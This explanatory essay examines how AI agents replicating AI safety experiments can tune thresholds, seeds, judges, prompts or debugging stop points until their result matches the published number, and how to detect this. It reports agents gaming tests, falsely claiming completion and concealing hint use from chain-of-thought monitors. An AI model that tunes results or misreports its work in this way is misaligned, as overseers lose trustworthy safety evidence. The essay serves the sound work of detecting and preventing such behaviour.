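# Detecting when AI agents tune safety replications to match the published result

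## How AI agents replicate experiments and how they are scored

A replication repeats a published experiment to see whether its result holds. Scientists have always done some of this work by hand, but not much, because it takes a long time and earns little credit. AI agents now do a growing share. An agent is a language model that repeatedly sends a command to a computer, reads the output and chooses the next command. It may run for minutes or for many hours, often with nobody approving the individual steps. Given a paper and a computer, it can install software, write code, run the experiment and write up the result. Researchers in machine learning, social science and, more recently, AI safety have used agents this way.

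Most people who assess an AI agent's replication check whether the agent's number agrees with the published one. But an experiment has many settings, and an agent that can see the published number can choose the settings that lead to it.

### From the paper to the report

The agent first reads the paper and identifies the claim, the method and the target, which is the published number or figure it will compare its own result with. It then downloads the original code or writes its own, fetches the data and runs the experiment. Finally, it compares its result with the target and writes a report on what it ran, what it measured and whether the published result held.

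*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 39 replication tasks from the social and behavioural sciences, calls these stages extraction, generation and interpretation. During generation, the agent could edit files, repair broken software and rerun the analysis until it had output it could interpret. Repeated runs are therefore normal, and nearly every replication leaves some discarded attempts. Most are discarded because of mundane problems such as a missing package or a misspelled file name, and readers don't normally expect the final report to list them.

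Replication tasks vary in how much the agent must supply for itself. In the easiest case, called reproduction, the original researchers have released their code and data, and the agent only has to get the code running. CORE-Bench tests reproduction, and its hardest version gives the agent the code, the data and a short description file but no instructions for running anything. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark's faults and added ten new tasks. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the revised version, and the next four each scored 97.4%. The tasks came from computer science, medicine and social science, so these scores are not success rates for safety experiments.

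Rebuilding the method from the text is harder because papers leave things out. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers from scratch without looking at the original code. The team had to ask the papers' authors for written clarifications. The best agent scored 21.0%, though newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. For social science, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that between 75% and 91% of the agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals, depending on the agent, but all of the agents had difficulty getting whole tables and whole papers right.

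An agent may also have to test the claim on new data. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the word "replication" for this case, although people commonly use it for the other cases too. Their agents designed and ran analyses competently but struggled to find suitable new data.

These distinctions are less clear in AI safety. The data are usually answers sampled from a language model, and sampling involves chance, so an agent that reruns the released code will collect new data, intentionally or not, unless it reuses stored answers. If the original model is no longer available and the agent uses a newer one, the object of study also changes.

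### The parts of a safety experiment

Many experiments on the behaviour of language models follow the same steps. The researchers choose a model, write prompts for it, and sample a number of answers. A judge, usually a second language model, scores each answer for the property of interest, such as deception. The researchers then use a threshold to turn each score into a yes or a no, and report the share of yeses.

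Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but monitoring helps only if the text reflects what influenced the model. The AI company Anthropic tested this by giving a model a hint about the answer to a question and checking whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

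Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, replicated a later experiment of this type on 11 models from six families. Some prompts gave a wrong answer in a tag next to the question (a plain hint), while others gave a rule from which the model would have to calculate the wrong answer (a calculated hint). A language model judge then checked whether the reasoning referred to or relied on the supplied answer or, for calculated hints, whether it carried out the calculation. The replication reproduced the main finding that models often followed plain hints without disclosing it, but followed calculated hints hardly more often than chance would predict.

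Dhoot also disclosed a change to the method. He kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without a hint in at least two of four attempts, so that he would not mistake a wrong answer due to ignorance for one due to the hint. On one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter cut the rate of following calculated hints to roughly half. Without the filter, the rate was close to the published figure. Both versions are defensible, and the filtered one is arguably better, but a replicator who cared only about matching the published result would have had a reason to drop the filter. A short report on a safety experiment like this one could easily leave out that choice.

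Results depend so heavily on the judge and the cut-off because the properties that interest safety researchers are rarely countable. A program can check whether a model chose option C more easily than whether the model's reasoning conceals why. Someone has to read the reasoning, and there is usually too much of it for people to read, so a language model judges it under written instructions. If the judge returns a score, someone has to decide how high a score must be to count. If it returns only yes or no, the wording of the instructions sets the cut-off. For example, "refers to the hint" will catch more answers than "refers to the hint and depends on it".

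Suppose a paper reports that a model hides the influence of a hint in 60 of 200 answers, or 30%. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 for concealment, and the researchers counted every answer that scored 5 or more as concealing. An agent that repeats the experiment matches the published result if its rate falls within a tolerance of 3 percentage points, which means 54 to 66 concealing answers out of 200.

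The choice of denominator also affects the result. If the model took the hint in 120 of the 200 answers, the same 60 concealments are 30% of all answers but 50% of those in which it took the hint. Dhoot reports the rates of taking hints and of concealing them separately, and found no clear relation between them across models. GPT-5.5 concealed most often but was only moderately inclined to take hints. A complete set of such choices (model version, prompt, random seed, judge, threshold, sample and exclusions) is called a configuration. Published papers seldom specify every part.

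### What the scores reward

The simplest way to score a replication is by numerical match, which checks whether the agent's number falls within a fixed tolerance of a target. In the invented hint experiment, a careful replication that yields 24% fails, while a careless one that yields 31% passes. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* uses both a looser measure, how often the signs agree, and a finer one, the percentage difference between the two numbers. All of these measures reward agreement regardless of how the agent got its number. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the older version of CORE-Bench that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the correct value from a file that came with the code.

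Other scorers use a rubric, a list of requirements that a language model checks one by one. The rubrics in PaperBench contain 8,316 weighted pass-or-fail items across the 20 papers. Some items concern the code and some concern whether the code ran, so an agent can earn a good part of the score for sound work that leads to the wrong number. The remaining items, called "Result Match", check whether the results agree with the paper. For these, the judging model sees the run's log and output files but not the source code. Starace and colleagues rerun every submission on a clean machine before grading it, which helps to separate real output from numbers the agent typed in by hand. Rerunning would not expose an agent that had tried nine configurations and submitted the tenth, because the tenth would also run on the clean machine.

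Rubrics are now used to train agents as well as test them. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent partly for how closely its figure resembled the original.

The agent may also have to judge whether the replication succeeded. In ReplicatorBench, it decides whether its result meets criteria that human researchers set beforehand, typically a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Human teams had already tried to replicate all 39 claims, and 20 met the criteria, so an agent that always declared success would be right about half the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CORE-Bench, by contrast, contains only results that are known to reproduce. Disagreeing with the paper is never correct on such a benchmark, so an agent trained or selected on it has no chance to learn that disagreement can be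 correct.

Outside a benchmark, there is no answer key. The agent runs the experiment, decides whether the result is close enough to the published one, and writes the conclusion that people will read. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat that conclusion as unverified until the logs support it, but an ordinary user reading the finished report may well accept it without checking.

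### Who replicates safety research

Until recently, hardly anyone systematically replicated safety papers. A 2025 complaint on the forum LessWrong helped to change that. A student at the University of Chicago wrote that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received safety papers. He said one was mostly false and its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. He did not name the paper and had not contacted its authors, and one reader objected that a charge without examples was impossible to assess. The post describes one group's experience and doesn't estimate how often safety papers fail to replicate.

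Another researcher replied that some results are real but fragile. They depend on details that the original researchers knew but did not write down, and a replicator who misses one will see the same failure as if the result were false. The student largely agreed, but he noted that many computer security papers had claimed effective methods for finding software bugs when the results depended on the random seed and on how bugs were counted. He argued that if reproducing a finding takes that much unwritten knowledge, the published claim was probably too broad. Both points seem right, and together they give an agent whose first number misses the target a legitimate reason to keep adjusting but no obvious place to stop.

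Second Look Research grew out of this complaint and ran a fellowship for replicating safety papers in the summer of 2026. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists the fellowship as one of two programmes at the university's Existential Risk Laboratory. The group's founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, gives three reasons for the work: researchers have an incentive to present their successes and bury their limitations, outsiders rarely engage with a paper closely enough to find the problems, and authors cannot be expected to answer every critic for years afterwards. The group builds each experiment from scratch as the paper describes it, because rerunning released code should return the same statistics whether or not the effect is real. The replicators then ask, for instance, whether the claim survives a statistical test, whether it holds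 beyond one family of models and whether the authors compared it with a proper baseline.

The founder expected most papers to hold up with at most a couple of very small issues. Some readers of the founding document were not persuaded that the work was needed. One asked for an example of a safety paper that had gone unquestioned for too long. The founder offered an early Redwood Research study of adversarial training, whose authors later acknowledged that parts of their write-up were misleading. Another reader suspected that the large AI companies already replicate whatever they intend to use. The founder doubted this and added that if they do, they don't share the results.

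Replications take modest amounts of money and time by the standards of the field. The student first estimated that checking how solid a paper is would take a junior researcher 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. A researcher who had gone through the process with another paper replied that it took far longer. Once working code exists, the group estimates that repeating an experiment on a new model costs between nothing and $5,000 and requires one typed command or, at most, one prompt to an AI agent. Writing up the results can take longer than the engineering, so as agents take over the engineering, people spend their time reading and interpreting the agents' reports.

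### Misleading evidence without intent to deceive

Several AI researchers have proposed letting agents do more and more of the research on alignment, i.e. on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and using the results to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to deploy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan could fail even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the work.

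Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results show about the real risk. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make mistakes, and because training favours whatever reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers do not notice. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make mistakes too, but they expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. In most sciences later experiments would correct the record, but an over-optimistic safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone had found the error.

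Bowkis and colleagues argue this rather than measure it, and some of their premises concern systems that do not exist yet. Their evidence about current models comes largely from outside safety research. They cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Bowkis and colleagues observe that tasks which appear clear-cut contain many small decisions about what to look for and how to interpret and present it. Replicating the hint experiment involves many such decisions, even though the final number either falls within the tolerance or does not. They also warn against counting related evidence as if it were independent. Ten papers that all rest on one unexamined assumption support a conclusion much less than ten independent papers would. Similarly, ten successful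 replications by copies of one model are much weaker evidence than ten independent replications if the copies share a habit of settling doubtful choices in favour of the published number.

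## What counts as tuning a replication to its target

Suppose the paper behind the invented hint experiment reports a concealment rate of 30% but does not state the judge's threshold. An agent tries a threshold of 5 and gets 24%. It then tries 4, so that more answers count as concealing, and gets 31%. In its report, the agent states that it scored 200 answers with a language model judge, used a threshold of 4 and found a rate of 31%, which is within the tolerance. All of this is true, but a reader who learned about the 24% would trust the 31% less.

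This is result-matching, which has three conditions:

1. Several configurations were available to the agent.
2. The agent's choice among them depended on how close their results came to the target.
3. The agent did not disclose this in its report.

Result-matching is a kind of specification gaming. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a paper on students who program with AI agents, describes specification gaming as satisfying "the literal objective rather than the intended one". In a replication, the literal objective is to get a number within the tolerance, and the intended one is to find out whether the published result holds.

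### Removing the conditions one at a time

If the paper fixes every setting and the agent runs that one configuration once, a result of 31% is evidence for the published claim. The definition requires only that other configurations were available, because an agent that can guess which threshold will raise the rate may run only that one (the problem of forking paths). Safety experiments nearly always allow other configurations, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that another trial takes seconds and costs pennies.

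Now suppose the agent could have used several thresholds and chose the one from an earlier paper by the same researchers, regardless of the rate it gave. If the agent doesn't mention the other thresholds, its report is incomplete, and a reader may want to know how much the threshold matters, but the omission doesn't push the rate towards 30%.

Finally, suppose the agent picks the threshold that comes closest to the published 30% and admits it: "The paper gives no threshold. A threshold of 5 gave 24% and a threshold of 4 gave 31%, so we used 4." This is open calibration, and it deceives nobody. The 31% is still very weak evidence that the published rate is right, because the agent would have used whichever threshold came closest. But the reader can see this and discount the number.

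### Echoing, error and p-hacking

An agent that echoes copies the published number, or one from a file shipped with the code, and presents it as a measurement. Fabrication includes echoing as well as making up numbers or runs. In both cases no experiment produced the number, so an auditor who looks for the run will not find it. Salunkhe and colleagues score an echoed number zero for this reason. Result-matching, however, involves a real run, and anyone who repeats it will get roughly the same number.

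Honest errors can also produce a match. An agent might read the judge's scale upside down and arrive at 31% by luck. That is not result-matching, because the agent did not choose that reading to get 31%.

Tuning a replication to its target most closely resembles p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-hacker tries different analyses until one is significant. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives a hypothetical example that shows how the two practices differ. A paper reports an effect of 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03, but its code and data yield 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08. The agent changes the control variables, drops part of the sample or redefines a variable until it arrives at the published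 estimate, and then describes the search as a robustness check. A p-hacker would accept an effect of 0.30 with a p-value of 0.01, but the agent would reject it and keep looking for 0.18. If the paper had reported no effect, the agent would try to avoid a significant result.

### Why intent is not a condition

A reader of the replication wants to know whether its 31% supports the published 30%. The answer is the same whether the agent meant to mislead, followed a habit, or acted on a person's wish for agreement. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes a hypothetical lead researcher who tells an agent to "make sure our reproduction aligns with the published findings".

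Intent is hard to establish even in people. Frank Dunnington, who measured a property of the electron in 1932, warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", as Klein and Roodman recount in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. The statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that only 3 experiments in 100,000 would match Gregor Mendel's theory as closely as Mendel's own pea experiments did. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* lists the possible explanations: Mendel or an assistant committed fraud, or he leaned towards the theory when classifying ambiguous peas, or he stopped counting when the ratio looked right. We can't tell from the published ratios which is correct. We can read a language model's chain of thought, but models often follow a hint without mentioning it, so the target may have influenced a model even if its chain of thought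 never mentions it.

Knowing the intent would still be useful. An agent that favours matching results out of habit will probably do so where a monitor can see it, while one that means to deceive may tamper with the record. The remedies differ too. Physicists often hide the answer from themselves until they finish the analysis, but Klein and Roodman state that this cannot remove intentional bias. If an agent knowingly deceived its users about a safety experiment, that would also be a safety finding, whatever happened to the replication.

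### Missing settings, retired judges and remembered numbers

Papers often omit the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Suppose an agent tries temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 and gets rates of 22%, 25% and 31%. Trying all three is good practice. If the agent reports all three, the reader learns that the published rate appears only at the highest temperature, which may be the most useful finding of the replication. If it reports only the 31%, it has tuned the replication to the published result. The agent might say that 1 is the default and that it would have used it anyway. That could be true, but the agent would not have to argue this if it had run the default first and stopped there.

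A retired judge is harder to deal with. The company that ran the original judge has withdrawn it, and four possible replacements, given the same answers, put the concealment rate at 19%, 23%, 29% and 36%. Choosing the one that comes closest to the old judge's 30% is unreliable, even though the replacement should behave like the old judge, because the rate also depends on the model under study. If that model conceals less than the paper reported, this method will pick an overly strict judge, whose false positives raise the rate to about the published figure. Two judges can also reach the same rate while disagreeing on individual answers, since each can flag 60 answers out of 200 with only 20 in common. If the original researchers released the old judge's scores, the agent can choose the replacement that best agrees with them answer by answer and then apply it to the new answers. Otherwise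 it should report all four rates.

An agent may also disclose everything and still mislead. Suppose it makes 20 attempts, one of which matches the published rate. It lists them all in an appendix and writes in the summary that it replicated the rate. In *Cargo Cult Science*, Richard Feynman (1974) described an advertisement claiming that a brand of cooking oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but no oil soaks through food at the right temperature, and all oils do at another. Feynman objected to what the advertisement implied, and the same objection applies to the agent's summary. Many readers won't reach the appendix, and a program that scores only the headline number doesn't use it. It therefore seems best to require disclosure in the same place as the claim, such as "One of 20 configurations came within the tolerance."

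In the last case, the model may have read the paper during training, so removing the number from the agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent doesn't know it. If the agent writes the number down from memory, it is echoing. If it uses the remembered number to choose among configurations, it is result-matching, just as if the number had been in its instructions. An agent may also remember a setting from the original experiment, such as the temperature. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have been trained on the papers' code and that a remembered fix would count as a successful reproduction. Using the real temperature from memory is not result-matching, because the agent is relying on better information about the method and not choosing by the outcome. The agent should still say where the setting came from, because a remembered setting and one chosen to fit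 the target look the same to an outsider.

### Debugging until the number agrees

If an agent looks for errors in its code only while its number differs from the paper's, and stops when the two match, the final number can be wrong even if every correction was right.

Suppose the code for the hint experiment gives a concealment rate of 24%, compared with the published 30%, and contains four errors. It cuts off long answers, so the judge misses some concealment, and it files some concealing answers as refusals. Correcting either error would raise the rate by 6 percentage points. The code also counts some concealing answers twice and treats "unclear" verdicts as concealment, and correcting either of these would lower the rate by 6 points. The rate would still be 24% after all four corrections, so the correct conclusion is that the published result did not replicate.

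The agent finds the errors in random order and stops as soon as its rate falls between 27% and 33%. There are six equally likely sequences of upward and downward corrections:

| Sequence of corrections | Rate after each, if the agent made all four | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| up, up, down, down | 30, 36, 30, 24 | 30% |
| up, down, up, down | 30, 24, 30, 24 | 30% |
| up, down, down, up | 30, 24, 18, 24 | 30% |
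| down, up, up, down | 18, 24, 30, 24 | 30% |
| down, up, down, up | 18, 24, 18, 24 | 24% |
| down, down, up, up | 18, 12, 18, 24 | 24% |

The agent reports a match in four of the six cases, although correct code would never produce one. A reviewer would approve every correction, because the fault lies in the agent's decision to stop correcting. The example uses invented numbers and a convenient symmetry, but the bias depends on neither. The rate changes as the agent corrects the code, so it has several chances to fall within the tolerance, and the agent stops the first time it does.

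An agent that stops looking for errors in its code once its result agrees with the published number meets the definition of tuning, unless it reports that it did so. Each version of the code is in effect a different configuration, because the errors change which answers count and how. The agent therefore chooses its final version by how close the result is to the target.

If most published results are right, an agent whose number disagrees with the paper's has probably made a mistake, so looking harder for mistakes at that point is a quick way to find errors. But when the paper is wrong, the same habit leads the agent to the paper's wrong number, and a replication is supposed to find such papers. An agent can avoid this by deciding on its list of checks beforehand and completing the list whatever the rate turns out to be.

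There is some indirect evidence that agents stop when the visible goal is met. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs. Agents submitted their work once the visible tests passed, and 97.4% of runs ended with more than half the budget unused. But in Salunkhe and colleagues' own machine learning replications, agents also gave up early without a match, so an early stop doesn't prove the agent was aiming at the target. Neither result comes from a safety experiment.

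### The same habit in physics

Physicists call this problem stopping bias, and Klein and Roodman think it is probably the most common kind of experimenter's bias in nuclear and particle physics. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 came out about 17 kilometres per second too low. Looking back on them in 1957, the physicist Raymond Birge suggested that an investigator searches for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops.

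Klein and Roodman also found that measurements of four quantities in particle physics tended to lie closer to the average accepted at the time than to the modern value. They warn that this does not prove bias, because experimenters who share a faulty technique would also agree with one another.

In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, expecting a value of 1, and got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. According to Jeng, the historian Peter Galison suspects that they corrected the errors that made their result too high and left alone those that made it too low. Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after he heard of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

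The best-known example is less certain. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops in an electric field, but his value was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later measurements were each a little higher than the last until they settled at the right value. According to him, physicists looked for a reason their number might be wrong when it was well above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when it was close to it.

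The published values do not show this slow climb. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists them in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Millikan's value was 1.592, and an X-ray measurement agreed with it in 1928. Later X-ray measurements gave 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, slightly above the modern value of 1.602. The change took about three years and came with a new method. DavePhD, writing on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, also rejects Feynman's account and quotes a physicist's 1935 review that describes two rival values, one from oil drops and one from X-rays. *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards agency NIST, also describes a conflict between two methods, which physicists resolved in the later 1930s by correcting the value used for the viscosity of air. SciPython's list includes only papers its compiler could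 find, and none from between 1917 and 1928, so it cannot rule out a drift in those years.

Feynman was partly right, though. In his 1929 survey of the physical constants, Birge set aside the new, higher X-ray value as suspect and averaged the lower ones. Millikan (1930), in *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants*, kept his own 1917 figure, with small corrections to the units. Respect for the accepted number seems to have delayed the move to the higher value by a few years at most.

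Historians have argued about whether Millikan left out oil drops because he disliked the charges they gave. Jeng writes that he left out a few drops for this reason. David Goodstein, who also studied Millikan's notebooks, told APS Physics that Millikan excluded drops because the observations were incomplete.

### The known result as a legitimate check

A serious objection is that when a paper leaves out details, checking for the published result is often the only way to find out whether the method has been rebuilt correctly. Careful replicators do this all the time, and Feynman himself recommended it. In the same address, he recalled a psychology student who wanted to know whether rats would behave as in an earlier experiment if she changed the conditions. He told her to repeat the earlier experiment in her own laboratory first and get the same result, because otherwise she could not tell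 what had caused any difference.

Some current projects build this check into their procedure. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to run many defensible versions of each analysis in 324 finance papers and count how many support the paper's claim. The agents first reproduce the main published estimate. An agent then finalizes the list of alternative analyses before any agent has seen their results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) is a similar project, in which a file for each paper lists "every headline estimate the reproduction must hit". Neither project concerns AI safety. Neither is result-matching, because both openly use the target as an entry requirement and draw their main findings from the other analyses.

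A replication differs because agreement with the headline figure is itself the finding. The agent can still check its work against the paper's other figures. Suppose the agent's model takes the hint in 70 of the 200 answers, compared with 120 in the paper. The agent finds that its code left the hint out of some prompts, fixes this and gets 118. It then runs the judge and reports whatever concealment rate comes out. That rate could be anything from zero to 59%, so it can still differ from the paper's. Successful agents in RECLAIM checked rebuilt parts against the paper's figures in this way. If the agent instead adjusts the settings until the concealment rate itself matches the paper's 30%, the replication no longer tests whether the finding holds.

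Matching intermediate figures is hard to distinguish from tuning to the headline when those figures together determine it. In the invented paper, the model takes 120 hints and conceals half of them, which fixes the headline at 30%. An agent that adjusts the prompts until the model takes 120 hints, then adjusts the judge until it finds concealment in half of those, has tuned its result to 30% without looking at the headline.

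The distinction also blurs when one intermediate figure is not enough to determine all the missing details. Two versions of the prompt might both lead the model to take about 120 hints but give concealment rates of 24% and 31%. If the agent sees both rates before choosing a version, nobody can be sure that the target did not influence its choice. The agent should either choose a version before running the judge or report both rates.

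When a paper reports only one figure, the agent may be able to recover a missing setting only by fitting it to that figure. This is honest if the agent calls the result a calibration. To test the paper's claim, the agent needs a figure it did not use for the fitting, such as the rate for a second model that the original researchers measured but did not publish. Feynman likewise argued that a finished theory should explain the facts that suggested it and also make "something else come out right, in addition".

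## How changing thresholds, seeds, judges and prompts produces agreement

An agent can tune a replication only if the settings it controls move the result far enough. Suppose the model in the invented hint experiment conceals the influence of hints in 20% of its answers, while the paper reports 30%. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the agent must raise its result by at least 7 points to claim a match. Researchers have recently measured how far changing the threshold, seed, judge or prompt moves a result, in several cases on safety experiments. Their figures can also be used to estimate how often a search would find a match by luck.

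### Thresholds

A judge scores 200 answers for concealment from 1 to 10. Forty answers score 7 or more, and another 22 score exactly 6. If the agent counts scores of 7 or more as concealment, the rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises the rate to 31%, although the model, the answers and the scores are the same. The agent doesn't have to rerun anything, because it can recount the stored scores in a fraction of a second.

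The size of the jump in the rate depends on how many answers score near the cut-off. Research on emergent misalignment provides a real example. Researchers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and find that it then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In most studies, a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values, and an answer counts as misaligned if its coherence is above 50 and its alignment is below 30.

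Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judge models, with the boundary score either included or left out, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. The boundary matters because a judge that replies with a single whole number can put many answers exactly on it. Averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability, made the rates near the boundary much steadier.

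The coherence threshold changes the denominator of the misalignment rate. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences and collected 1,200 answers. The judge rated 918 of them coherent, and 54 of those misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers.

Some conclusions hold when the threshold changes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied cut-offs from 20 to 40 to stored scores from 75 training runs. The average reduction in emergent misalignment grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but its direction was the same in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off. Moving this threshold would therefore barely help an agent reproduce the direction, but would let it choose the size of the reduction from a fourfold range.

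*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by recomputing its results at 15 combinations of the two thresholds and reporting how closely the ranking of models at each combination matches the ranking at the default. An agent replicating a safety experiment could do the same with almost no extra work, since the scores already exist.

### Seeds

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. With a new seed, the model gives a different set of answers to the same questions. The measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent answers. For a rate of 20% and 200 answers, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a gain of 7 points is unlikely to occur by chance.

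To measure how seeds affect refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 4.9% to 12.0% did. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how the hardware adds numbers and to inconsistency in the judge.

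These percentages don't measure how far the overall refusal rate moved, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows this on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge decides which of two models gave the better answer. Yorke ran the same judge three times on the same answers at a temperature of 0. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but pairs of runs disagreed about the outcome on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Trying new seeds is therefore unlikely to move an average much, though it works well for an agent that wants one striking example.

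Restarting the agent can matter more than reseeding the experiment. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, a general machine learning task. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Scores typically varied more between identical runs of one pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. Retraining a finished program hardly changed its score, so the agents must have written different programs each time. Similarly, a user who starts a replication agent ten times and keeps the report that matches the published result has searched ten configurations, even if each agent tried only one.

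Choosing runs by their results can also favour faulty ones. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data.

### Judges

When an agent replaces the judge, every score can change at once, often in the same direction. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to judge the same 190 turns from conversations in which an attacker tried to obtain harmful help. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the turns as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. On all 14 turns where only one judge chose that label, the judge was GPT-4o. *MUSE* adopted GPT-5.2 because it was more conservative and because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test. An agent trying to match a published 12% would have a reason to choose GPT-4o.

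An agent can get a similar effect by rewording the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and had one judge model score them under 12 sets of instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang does not establish which wording is most accurate, so an agent could defend any of them.

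The effect varied widely. For GPT-4.1, the rate moved by only 2.1 points across the 12 wordings. The rate moved by 39.6 points for responses to requests for copyrighted text, by 4.3 for those about chemical and biological weapons, and not at all for those involving harassment. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. They can also disagree about whether a chain of thought conceals a hint, so wording may move concealment rates by an amount closer to the copyright figure than to the harassment one.

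Some other safety experiments found less disagreement. *VEILED-SH* (2026) compared three judges on the same responses to questions about self-harm, and the share they rated fully acceptable differed by 0.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the model and type of user. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared judges of emergent misalignment using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two newer judges reached 0.90 and 0.76 against GPT-4o. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a much lower kappa, about 0.23, across seven safety judges. Some of those judges detect compliance with the request and others detect content in listed categories, so they partly measure different things. A shared definition probably helps, but Zhang's 12 wordings had one and still produced different results.

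Even when agreement is high, an agent has some room to tune the result. The 7.8 points in *VEILED-SH* would be enough to move a rate from 20% to within 3 points of 30%.

### Prompts

The prompts for the model under study are the hardest setting to constrain, because an agent can reword a question indefinitely, while a threshold on a ten-point scale has only ten possible values. In the opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) call it PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") when researchers adjust prompts until the results support their hypotheses. An agent running a replication can do the same, with the published number as the known outcome.

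*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how far results can move with the choice of configuration. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number (the anchor) to pull a person's later estimate towards it. It covered 2,430 configurations, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each configuration, it calculated an index that is 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

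The results, sorted from lowest to highest, form a specification curve that runs from strongly negative values, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, through zero to more than 1.0. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could report that language models anchor like people, more than people, not at all or in reverse. They could even pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

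The demonstration doesn't concern safety, and wording doesn't account for the whole range, because the model and the outlier rule varied too. Some of the choices change the question under study. A distant anchor may really have a different effect from a near one, and a paper would normally state which it used. An agent replicating a particular paper would therefore have fewer configurations to choose from, but if the paper describes its system prompt only as "a human-like persona", the agent still has to choose the wording.

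### Forking paths

An agent can also reach the target after running a single analysis. *The garden of forking paths*, a 2013 paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, explains how. Standard statistical reasoning assumes that the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. If the data influence the choice of analysis, the result is biased, even if the analyst tried no others and did not mean to cheat.

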